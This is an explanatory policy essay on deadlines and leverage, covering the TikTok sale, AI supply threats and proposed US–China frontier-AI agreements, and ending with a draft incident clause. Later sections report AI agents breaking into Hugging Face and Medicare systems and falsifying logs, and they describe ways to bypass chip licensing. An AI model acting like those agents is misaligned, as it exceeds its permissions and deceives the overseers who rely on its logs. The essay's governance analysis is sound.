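Trump did not use the extension that Congress had provided. His April order, *Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (White House, 2025), cited only his general authority as president. He would have struggled to meet the law's conditions then, since TikTok's chief executive did not tell staff that agreements were in place until December (Fortune, 2025).

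The ban therefore remained law throughout, and the app stores relied on the government's promise not to prosecute them. In his first order, in January, Trump barred the Justice Department from ever penalising the companies for what they did during the delay or before it, and told the attorney general to inform them in writing that they had broken no law. He repeated both instructions in September. This reassured the companies, but it also meant no penalties built up while the sale was pending.

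The sale closed on 22 January 2026, one day before the last delay ran out, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). A new American joint venture took over the app. CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* reports that Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45 percent of the venture, and eight other investors own about 35 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the law would have treated the venture as foreign-controlled. The venture will retrain TikTok's recommendation algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle will check the source code.

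The law also rules out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm. In March 2026, two shareholders in competing companies sued, claiming that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, according to Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority*. The Business Times' *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress* reports that members of Congress from both parties had already asked whether China could still influence the algorithm. The White House says the venture controls the algorithm and outside security partners monitor it. Congress had let the president decide whether a sale qualified, so he could soften the demand as well as delay it.

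The extensions seem both to have weakened the demand and to have helped produce a deal. In the earlier model, a target complies only if C < (q − s)L, where C is what it loses by complying, L is what it loses if punished, q is the chance of punishment if it refuses, and s is the chance of punishment if it complies. With L at 100, s at 0.1 and q at 0.6, as before, a target with a C of 40 complies. If repeated delays reduce q to 0.45, the right-hand side falls from 50 to 35 and the target refuses. If the threatener then relaxes its terms until C is 30, the target complies. A threatener that has postponed several times can therefore still get an agreement if it asks for less.

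ByteDance had reason to put q low because it had already outlasted an order to divest that Trump signed in August 2020. But nobody knows what strict enforcement in January 2025 would have achieved. ByteDance might have let the app close in the United States instead of selling it, and the delays preserved a business that somebody would want to buy. Trump also wanted Americans to keep using TikTok, so he might have accepted similar terms in the first month.

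Unlike the first four delays, the last one followed a framework agreement and gave the parties time to complete a particular transaction. That is close to what Congress had in mind when it required evidence of progress.

Congress could also have moved the deadline, but it left the law at 270 days. Senator Ed Markey's bill, the *Extend the TikTok Deadline Act*, would have changed this to 540 days, moving the deadline to 16 October 2025. The app stores could then have relied on a law instead of a promise.

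### Finding a replacement

A threat to withhold something weakens as soon as the other side can get it elsewhere. When OpenAI announced that it would leave Cursor, Anthropic offered more capacity within hours. The Pentagon had OpenAI's agreement on the night it excluded Anthropic. A supplier threatened with losing a customer can also look for new ones. The threatened party starts looking when it learns of the threat, so the other party can lose leverage through a threat it never carries out. If the clinic's supplier hints at a cut-off in March and drops the idea in April, the clinic may still finish moving to a competitor in May.

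Open-weight models, whose core parameters anyone can download, make a particularly durable replacement because a customer with a copy can keep running it whatever its developer later decides. These models have also become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. By contrast, they say, nobody used R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

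Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index of many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber lag at four to seven months in the summer, down from a range of six to ten months for earlier models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

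The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that leading developers don't always release their best models.

### How much notice can a threat survive?

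Suppose a supplier announces today that it will cut off a customer's access to its newest model in N months, and the customer can get an equally good substitute in g months. If g is greater than N, the customer will have neither for g − N months; otherwise, there will be no gap.

Epoch estimates that the best open model today is about as good as the best closed model of four months ago. If that lag holds, an open model will match today's best closed model in about four months, so g is 4. One month's notice then leaves three months in which the denial hurts, and six months' notice leaves none.

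| Months until a substitute arrives (g) | Effect after 1 month's notice | After 3 months' notice | After 6 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Epoch's average) | 3 months | 1 month | None |
| 6 (Epoch's stricter test) | 5 months | 3 months | None |
| 7 (upper estimate for cyber) | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |

In its average lag, Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model must score higher.

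In a real dispute, g could be quite different. If a model has already been on sale for three months, a competitor may match it within one more month. If another company already sells something as good, g is close to zero. But a customer also needs time to test a substitute and connect it to its own systems. A small software company might do this in a week, while the Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude.

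The calculation also assumes that the customer loses only the model named in the notice. The supplier may withhold its later models too. After four months the customer would have a substitute for the old model, but the supplier's other customers would by then be using a newer one, so the customer would stay about four months behind for as long as the denial lasted. Epoch measures this difference at eight points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A coding company could lose business over a difference of that size if its competitors had the newest models, while a clinic that uses a model to check its bills might never notice it.

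A contract can set separate notice periods for existing and future models. OpenAI's notice to Cursor worked this way, so OpenAI did not have to wait eleven weeks before its decision had any effect.

### A penalty already imposed

Once the clinic has left its supplier, it can no longer threaten to leave and can only offer to come back, which usually gives it less leverage. The clinic would have to pay to move a second time, and it may have signed a two-year contract with a competitor. The supplier may have dismissed the staff who served the clinic, and will doubt that the clinic intends to return.

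The E3 were in this position once UN sanctions on Iran had returned. They could no longer threaten a snapback. They could offer to help lift the sanctions, but only the Security Council could lift them, and the United States could veto that. The E3 could have stopped the process themselves until the thirty days ran out, so imposing the penalty left them with less to offer in return for compliance.

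After a penalty is imposed, how much leverage remains depends on whether the harm continues. Sanctions that cost a country money every month still give leverage because they can be lifted, but a fine that a company has already paid gives none unless the regulator can refund it. If the United States had forced TikTok out of the app stores in January 2025, its users would have gradually moved to other apps, and an offer to let it back in would have been worth less each month. For the same reason, it is better for a threatener to impose part of a penalty first and hold the rest back, as the clinic does when it withholds a fifth of its monthly fee.

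### Waiting to grow stronger

A party that expects to be stronger next year has a good reason to delay, because it will get better terms then. To keep the other side patient, it may promise not to exploit its new strength. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why the other side may not believe the promise even if neither side is lying or misinformed. Once the growing party is stronger, it will benefit from demanding more, and no authority above states can hold it to its promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and considers it the basis of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

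The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) worked out when bargaining fails for this reason. Suppose two states, A and B, share a benefit worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the remaining 80 every year. A would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year, but a 70 percent chance from next year on.

If B fights now, it can expect 70 percent of 80, or 56 a year. If B waits, A will expect 56 a year from a war and accept nothing less in a deal, leaving B with 44. A could offer B the whole 100 this year, but if B cares enough about the future, one good year does not make up for losing 12 in every later year, so B attacks. Both states would have preferred a permanent split of 58 for B and 42 for A, since they can expect only 56 and 24 from a war now. But A cannot convince B that A will still settle for 42 next year.

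For states that value the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for a breakdown comes to

A′ − A > 100 − (A + B),

where A and B here stand for what each state could secure by fighting now, and A′ for what A could secure next year. The left-hand side is the shift in power, and the right-hand side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example the shift is 56 − 24 = 32 and the saving is 100 − (24 + 56) = 20, so bargaining fails. If war destroyed two fifths of the benefit, the shift would be 24 and the saving 40, and B would wait. Large, fast changes are therefore dangerous, particularly when the forceful option costs little.

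The same reasoning applies to milder uses of power, such as leaving a deal or imposing sanctions. The E3 triggered the snapback in 2025 partly because their right to do so was about to expire, after which they would have had much less leverage to hold Iran to a promise to cooperate.

Commitment problems are smaller between commercial partners because courts can hold them to their promises. OpenAI was a much stronger company in 2026 than when it made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, but its contract meant it still had to give something in return for ending that exclusivity. Governments have more trouble binding themselves. Powell lists the inability of one Congress to bind the next among the reasons commitments fail. A company may therefore doubt a concession that the next government can reverse.

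Some concessions shift power to the side that receives them. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights, high ground that gives whoever holds it a military advantage, so a state that gives up such territory is in a weaker position in the next negotiation. Handing over advanced chips or a model's parameters could have a similar effect. According to Powell, Fearon later showed that such concessions need not lead to war if power shifts smoothly with each one. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the weaker side would rather concede than fight. This avoids war, but the weaker side may eventually give away most of what it had.

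The parties could instead bargain over the growth itself. If A limited its arms purchases, for example, B would have less reason to attack. This works only if B can see what A is building, and factories and large data centres are easier to see than better training methods.

### Ways to slow the loss, and what they cost

If a developer sells a year of access for a single payment, the customer has nothing left to withhold after the first day. With release in instalments, each side can withhold the next payment or the next month of access. The 2007 plan for North Korea delivered fuel oil in instalments for this reason. But the parties must check compliance before every instalment, and they may quarrel over each check. Customers also find it hard to build a product on access that may end next month. Neither side has anything left to withhold after the last instalment, so a developer worried about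 a customer's behaviour in the second year should not deliver everything in the first.

In escrow, a neutral third party holds something valuable and releases it when a stated event occurs. The clinic's supplier could put a deposit in escrow and get it back after six months without billing errors. The clinic couldn't spend the money in the meantime, and the supplier couldn't withdraw it once the clinic had signed. The supplier would lose the use of its money, and someone would still have to decide whether the event had occurred. A customer might also want a copy of the model's parameters in escrow, so that it could keep running the model if the developer withdrew. This would protect the customer but reduce the developer's leverage, and anyone who stole the copy would have a frontier model.

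One developer's denial may have no effect because another sells something as good. If several suppliers act jointly, the customer cannot simply switch to a competitor. But even if every closed developer joined, g in the notice calculation would rise only to roughly the lag of open models, so the coalition might gain just four to seven months. Each member would also be tempted to leave the coalition and sell to the customer, and companies that coordinate risk antitrust lawsuits. States can coordinate export controls without that legal risk, but they have to agree on when to lift them.

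A default that takes effect without a new decision prevents the party making a threat from letting its own deadline pass without consequence. The TikTok ban took effect this way on 19 January 2025, without any further vote, but enforcing it still required the attorney general to act. Congress had written that the attorney general "shall" investigate violations and pursue penalties, but the president ordered otherwise. A technical default, such as an access key that expires unless both sides renew it, would not need an official to enforce it. But it would also cut off a hospital whose renewal was lost, or end a negotiation that needed one more week.

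Allowing only one extension, with conditions, is a compromise between a rigid deadline and endless delays. Under the TikTok law, a full 90-day extension would have ended on 19 April 2025, five months before the framework agreement. If the parties had believed in that limit, they might have negotiated faster, or the sale might have failed. They had little reason to believe in it, because the president could prolong the delay by not enforcing the ban. A limit in a contract is weak for a similar reason, since the two parties can amend it whenever they both want more time. The limit holds better if someone who would be hurt by another delay has to agree to the change.

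## Could states write such sequences into an agreement on frontier AI?

States could write dated steps and automatic consequences into an agreement on frontier AI, and researchers have already proposed much of what it would contain. The harder questions are how governments would check what another country's chips are computing and why the country in the lead would accept limits. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. They set a date for the next round of talks but no penalty for missing it.

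### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, expects AI that far surpasses humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Four of MIRI's researchers drafted an agreement to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with an executive council that would begin with only those two members.

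Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could assemble more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025). An H100 at half its peak speed can perform roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level but only a week to reach the level that requires approval. The limit on unmonitored chips is therefore much better at preventing the largest runs than unapproved smaller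 ones.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years and would not need approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

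If a state broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Depending on what the state was building, they could then disrupt the project by other means, possibly including sabotage or an air strike. Much would depend on the council's voting rules. If the council can act only when both founding members agree, neither can be outvoted, and a dispute between them could end as badly as the one over Resolution 1441.

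Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not want such an agreement yet. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then working up to the full limits in stages.

### How earlier treaties end

The limits in this draft could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting them, such as years of demonstrated success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but leave the details open. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper from a July workshop, concentrates on those details. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computing used in a training run. In its scenario, a few countries outside the agreement have some ability to develop frontier AI. No member can switch off another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

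Finke surveyed arms control and environmental agreements to see how they end.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice for withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until at least the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, now unlimited | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 |
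| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left, but Russia and the United States accuse each other of violations |
| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody has left |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | Expired in 2009, and its successor New START expired in 2026 |
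| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 1 year | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

None of these agreements specifies an achievement that would end it. They mostly regulate how a state can leave before the agreement has served its purpose. Finke writes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, but Article X requires three.

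The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal but does not specify what happens if a state suspends its notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the three months ended. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day. Many governments rejected this, and the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal. An AI agreement should therefore state whether a party that resumes a suspended withdrawal must give the full notice again.

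### Conditions for loosening the limits

Finke envisages raising the computing cap in steps, each with its own relaxation condition, and judges possible conditions by four criteria. The parties can meet an accurate condition only if the danger has really fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. The other two criteria are how much freedom each state keeps to change its mind and whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully.

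| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits have no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
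| Conditions that the parties agree on later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed date gets a low grade for accuracy partly because developers can prepare for it and start very large training runs the next day. Someone who wants to keep the limits could manipulate a condition based on incidents by causing one on purpose. If ending the limits requires a global project that includes a particular country, that country can keep them in place by refusing to join.

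Progress in preparedness is rated highest for accuracy, but the parties would need a test for it. Finke discusses a 2025 experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to trick a protected model. Nobody got it to give harmful answers to all ten test questions. In a later public test, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that had relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too early.

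Finke ranks accuracy as most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would probably care more about keeping their freedom to act, and might accept little beyond a fixed date.

### Five years, and four months' notice

Nobody can yet write a good test of preparedness, so Finke recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it and proposed them to the parties. The ozone convention is a partial precedent. In 1985 it committed states mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would instead impose the limits immediately, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

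If the parties can't agree on conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. An extension needs their agreement, so the limits would apparently lapse if they stayed deadlocked. This is the reverse of the Iran snapback, and it favours any party that wants the limits to end. A country that expected to win an unrestricted race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to lapse.

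Five years is also a long time to leave a cap unchanged. If the number of operations needed for a given level of ability kept falling to a third each year, a run at the cap after five years would produce a system as capable as one that takes about 240 times as many operations today (3⁵ = 243). A cap would probably slow this progress, since researchers need computing power for their experiments, but Finke accepts that it would not stop AI from improving.

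A state could leave early, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre. Suppose such a country acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins construction, and a member that sees this announces its withdrawal. If the notice period is longer than the construction time, the outsider can begin training above the cap while the member still has to observe it. Finke uses the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months according to Epoch AI, rather than the twelve months that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take.

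The calculation assumes that the member detects the outsider's data centre as soon as construction begins. If construction takes B months and the member notices it after d months, the notice period can be at most B − d months. For example, if construction takes four months and the member notices it after two, a four-month notice period would leave the member bound by the cap for two months after the data centre was ready.

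The remaining members have the opposite interest, because they can also use the notice period to persuade the departing state to stay. Four months is fairly short for this, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements studied by Koremenos and Nau. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

### Chips that stop without permission

Finke also mentions a more favourable case, in which the members hold the "keys" to each other's AI infrastructure. They could then penalise a breach without sanctions or a new vote, because the chips would stop working unless every required party kept renewing its permission.

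Suppose the United States and China agree that each chip in a large data centre needs a new licence every 30 days. The licence is a short digital message naming the chip and the amount of computing it may do. Both governments sign the message, and the chip checks the signatures and counts its own use. If China believes that an American company has broken the agreement, it stops signing that company's licences, and the chips stop working when their current licences run out. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes a version called "offline licensing", in which the chip doesn't need an internet connection because its owner can load the licence by hand.

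| What the chip needs | What its owner could do without it |
|---|---|
| A secret key of its own | Use one licence on many chips |
| A counter that the owner can't reset | Use an old licence again |
| Firmware that rejects unapproved changes | Install a version that skips the check |
| Protection against physical tampering | Bypass the check in the circuit, or extract the secret key |

Some of this exists in Nvidia's H100, which can confirm that its firmware is genuine and prove its identity to another computer, a process called remote attestation. But Nvidia designed these features mainly to protect customers' data, not to resist an owner with a government laboratory. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts keys from protected Intel and AMD server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. They showed that it could also undermine Nvidia's attestation.

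Scher and colleagues think such technical controls are at an early stage. They point out that owners could refuse to install new firmware, so inspectors would first have to find the chips and get physical access to them. Until then, the system would cover only new chips, and a country could keep training on its old ones.

The political obstacles may be larger. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied there were any and argued publicly against kill switches in chips. Under mutual licensing, each government would have to give its rival a kill switch for its own chips. China, for example, could stop signing licenses in response to a tariff. The country with more chips would also lose more from a mutual shutdown.

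The parties could require signatures from any three of five countries, so that no single government could stop the chips. The United States and China would then each have to accept that the others could outvote it. The parties could also limit the lock to the large clusters needed for training, so that a shutdown would not cut off people who only use existing models.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

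States could also try to restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state holds back because it expects to be sabotaged.

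The threats become more severe at each step. A rival might first spy on the project, then covertly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling systems with cyber weapons, and ultimately bomb the site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already close to this position, because an important AI project is easy to sabotage and hard to protect.

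The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power expects retaliation if it attacks. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. The step forbidden under MAIM is a bid for dominance, which is harder to recognize because companies train AI models all the time, and a rival has to decide when ordinary progress has become such a bid. Many companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so states relying on MAIM would have to compel them to stop. Schelling thought it was harder to make someone stop an action than to deter them from starting it.

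States may also struggle to see each other's progress, a difficulty Jason Ross Arnold emphasises in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state may act too late if it underestimates a rival's progress, or attack a harmless project if it overestimates it. Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the arrangement is stable only if states can see into each other's projects and sabotage them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let in a rival's spies. They rate the risk of war as high. Even successful sabotage might delay a project by only a few months if the developer kept copies of its work elsewhere.

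Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer some of these concerns in their proposal. They want states to explain the ladder to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow more transparency, eventually including inspections. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need perfect information and that states can clarify their red lines over time. An obvious candidate for a red line is a project in which AI systems improve AI with little human involvement.

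These replies make MAIM safer by making it more like a treaty. Agreed red lines would give states a common trigger, and inspections would give them some evidence that someone had crossed a line. But there would still be no cure period, and no promise that the attacks would stop if the project stopped.

### What states can verify

A gigawatt-scale data centre is hard to hide. Satellite images can show its construction and cooling equipment, and it uses as much electricity as a city. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which makes new ones easier to track. Governments could therefore learn a fair amount about where computing power is concentrated, although smuggled chips and older stocks would leave gaps.

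A company can use chips located in another country. On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An agreement that counted only the chips inside each country would miss the computing power that its companies rent abroad.

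Learning what the chips are doing is harder still. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would rerun a few short sections to check that the fingerprints matched. If the records accounted for only half of what the chips could have computed, the inspectors would ask about the rest. But a developer won't readily show its model to a rival's inspectors, so the two sides would need a secure place to run the checks, with equipment they both trusted.

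Ordinary computer logs would not be enough. Agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports.

Finke's cap would require governments to add up the computing used in a training run, even if a developer had divided it among several sites. Licensed chips would count some of this automatically, but inspectors would still have to look for unlicensed ones. Scher and colleagues' ban on research is the hardest part to check, because better training methods can fit in a notebook and thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could develop them. MAIM has no agreed inspections, so each state would have to rely on its spies.

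### The talks between Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September. After the presidents met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

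ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of their next exchange. The White House promised it "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. Neither announcement mentions a consequence for missing the date.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the meeting for 27 November. It is unclear whether they met that day. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that does not seem to have counted as the next exchange. Five days later, 财新网's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due in November.

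玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that came closer to a conditional demand than the announcements did. It suggested that the two sides decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side fails to report. Those choices would supply a trigger, a deadline, a demand and a consequence.

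Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to legally require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, a break-in that caused no such harm might go unreported.

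Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi did say that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Without a text, the two governments could disagree about what counts as a major operation, or whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

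The United States and China can agree on dates when they want to. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", the newspaper's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

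### The case against an agreement

The US government has reasons to refuse limits even if it could verify them. Bessent argues that American developers need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says cyberattackers already use. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, so a government that trusts its own developers more than it trusts China to comply would be exchanging an existing advantage for a promise.

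An agreement also helps those who stay outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. They expect the two countries to get nearly everyone to join through incentives and, if necessary, sanctions. This may be optimistic, since the UN has struggled to run its restored sanctions on Iran.

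Effective verification would intrude on national sovereignty. Inspectors might have to enter data centres that are also used for military work, and could leak what they learn. Under some of Finke's options, a council of foreign experts could decide when a country may resume developing a technology that its own government considers safe. Governments have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections, but the nuclear powers kept their weapons, and most other countries had none to give up.

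Governments could also abuse the powers they would gain from tracking chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, because perhaps ten people or fewer might control it. That reply depends on developers being able to build superintelligence soon and keep it under control. Someone who doubts either would see a new surveillance system set up to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

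The comparison depends on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and at that level even decades of lost economic growth could be worth accepting. A government that puts the chance at one in 100,000 would want the medicines and the growth, and would see little reason to let its rival's inspectors into its data centres.

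## What would a workable clause in an AI deployment agreement contain?

A workable clause would require a developer to report a break-in by its model within three days, hand over its logs and repair the fault. If the developer missed a deadline, the clause would restrict the model's use in steps. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI platform Hugging Face and of Australia's Medicare system. Under such a clause, the Australian government could have received a warning almost four weeks sooner, but only if the clause covered models that OpenAI had not released. The clause would have been too slow to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

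### An illustrative clause

The illustrative clause below is for an agreement in which a developer supplies a model to a government for its agencies and contractors. "Tools" means anything that lets the model browse the web, run code or operate other software.

1. This clause applies if the supplied model enters an outside computer system without the permission of the system's owner. A password that someone has left exposed online does not count as permission.
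2. The clock starts when the developer learns of the access, or when the monitoring listed in this agreement should have revealed it, whichever comes first.
3. Within 72 hours, the developer tells the system's owner and the government's named contact what it knows. By day 5 it gives its logs to an evaluator whom both sides chose when they signed. By day 15 it delivers a repair plan, and by day 30 the evaluator checks the repair.
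4. A developer that misses a date or fails the check has three more days to comply. The model then automatically loses access to tools. Ten days after the missed date, the government may stop new agencies and contractors from using the model. After 24 days, it may stop all use under this agreement.
5. The evaluator may postpone the remaining dates once, by 14 days, if the developer has handed over its logs and stopped the access. The 72-hour deadline cannot move.
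6. If the access continues or threatens serious harm, the government may cut off the model's tools immediately. It must give written reasons within 24 hours, and the cut-off ends after seven days unless the evaluator finds that the danger remains.
7. All limits end within two working days once the evaluator confirms that the developer has found the cause, that the model no longer repeats the behaviour in agreed tests, and that monitoring would catch a repeat. The government cannot add conditions.

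### Why these dates and limits

The clause is triggered when a model accesses a system without permission, because the system's owner can confirm that this happened. Nobody has to decide what the model intended or how much harm it did.

The clause can allow the first notice to be incomplete. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It expanded its account on 27 July and corrected it on 30 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI (2026) likewise issued a first statement on 21 July and an update on 29 July. A developer that must explain everything in its first report will wait until it can. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company notified Australia late because it wanted to understand more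 of the facts first, and he now thinks it is better to tell people early, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The clause would require the developer to hand over its logs by day 5, but not its conclusions. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack 37 days after linking its agents to the attack, so a full explanation within a week is unrealistic. A repair plan by day 15 seems feasible, because OpenAI reports that it shut down the main group of models involved within three days, though it found and shut down one more version on the ninth day.

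The independent check, due by day 30, has the hardest deadline to meet. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their analysis of the attack on day 37, which would miss that deadline but fall within the extension. Testing a repair may take longer than studying what the agents had done, as they did. The evaluator grants the extension because the two parties might otherwise keep agreeing to postpone.

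The clause removes tools first because a model without them can still draft and summarise but can't easily reach anyone else's computer. Barring new users comes second because it costs the developer future income without disrupting agencies that already depend on the model. Stopping all use comes last because it also hurts the government. Even with the extension, all use could stop by day 68, before an open-weight model is likely to have caught up.

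The three extra days in paragraph 4 are a short cure period, and a government that lets them pass without acting should reserve its rights in writing. Because of the last sentence of paragraph 7, the developer knows exactly what will end the matter, an assurance Anthropic lacked in February. Naming the evaluator in advance avoids a weakness of the White House accord, under which each company picks its own auditor.

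### The attack on Hugging Face

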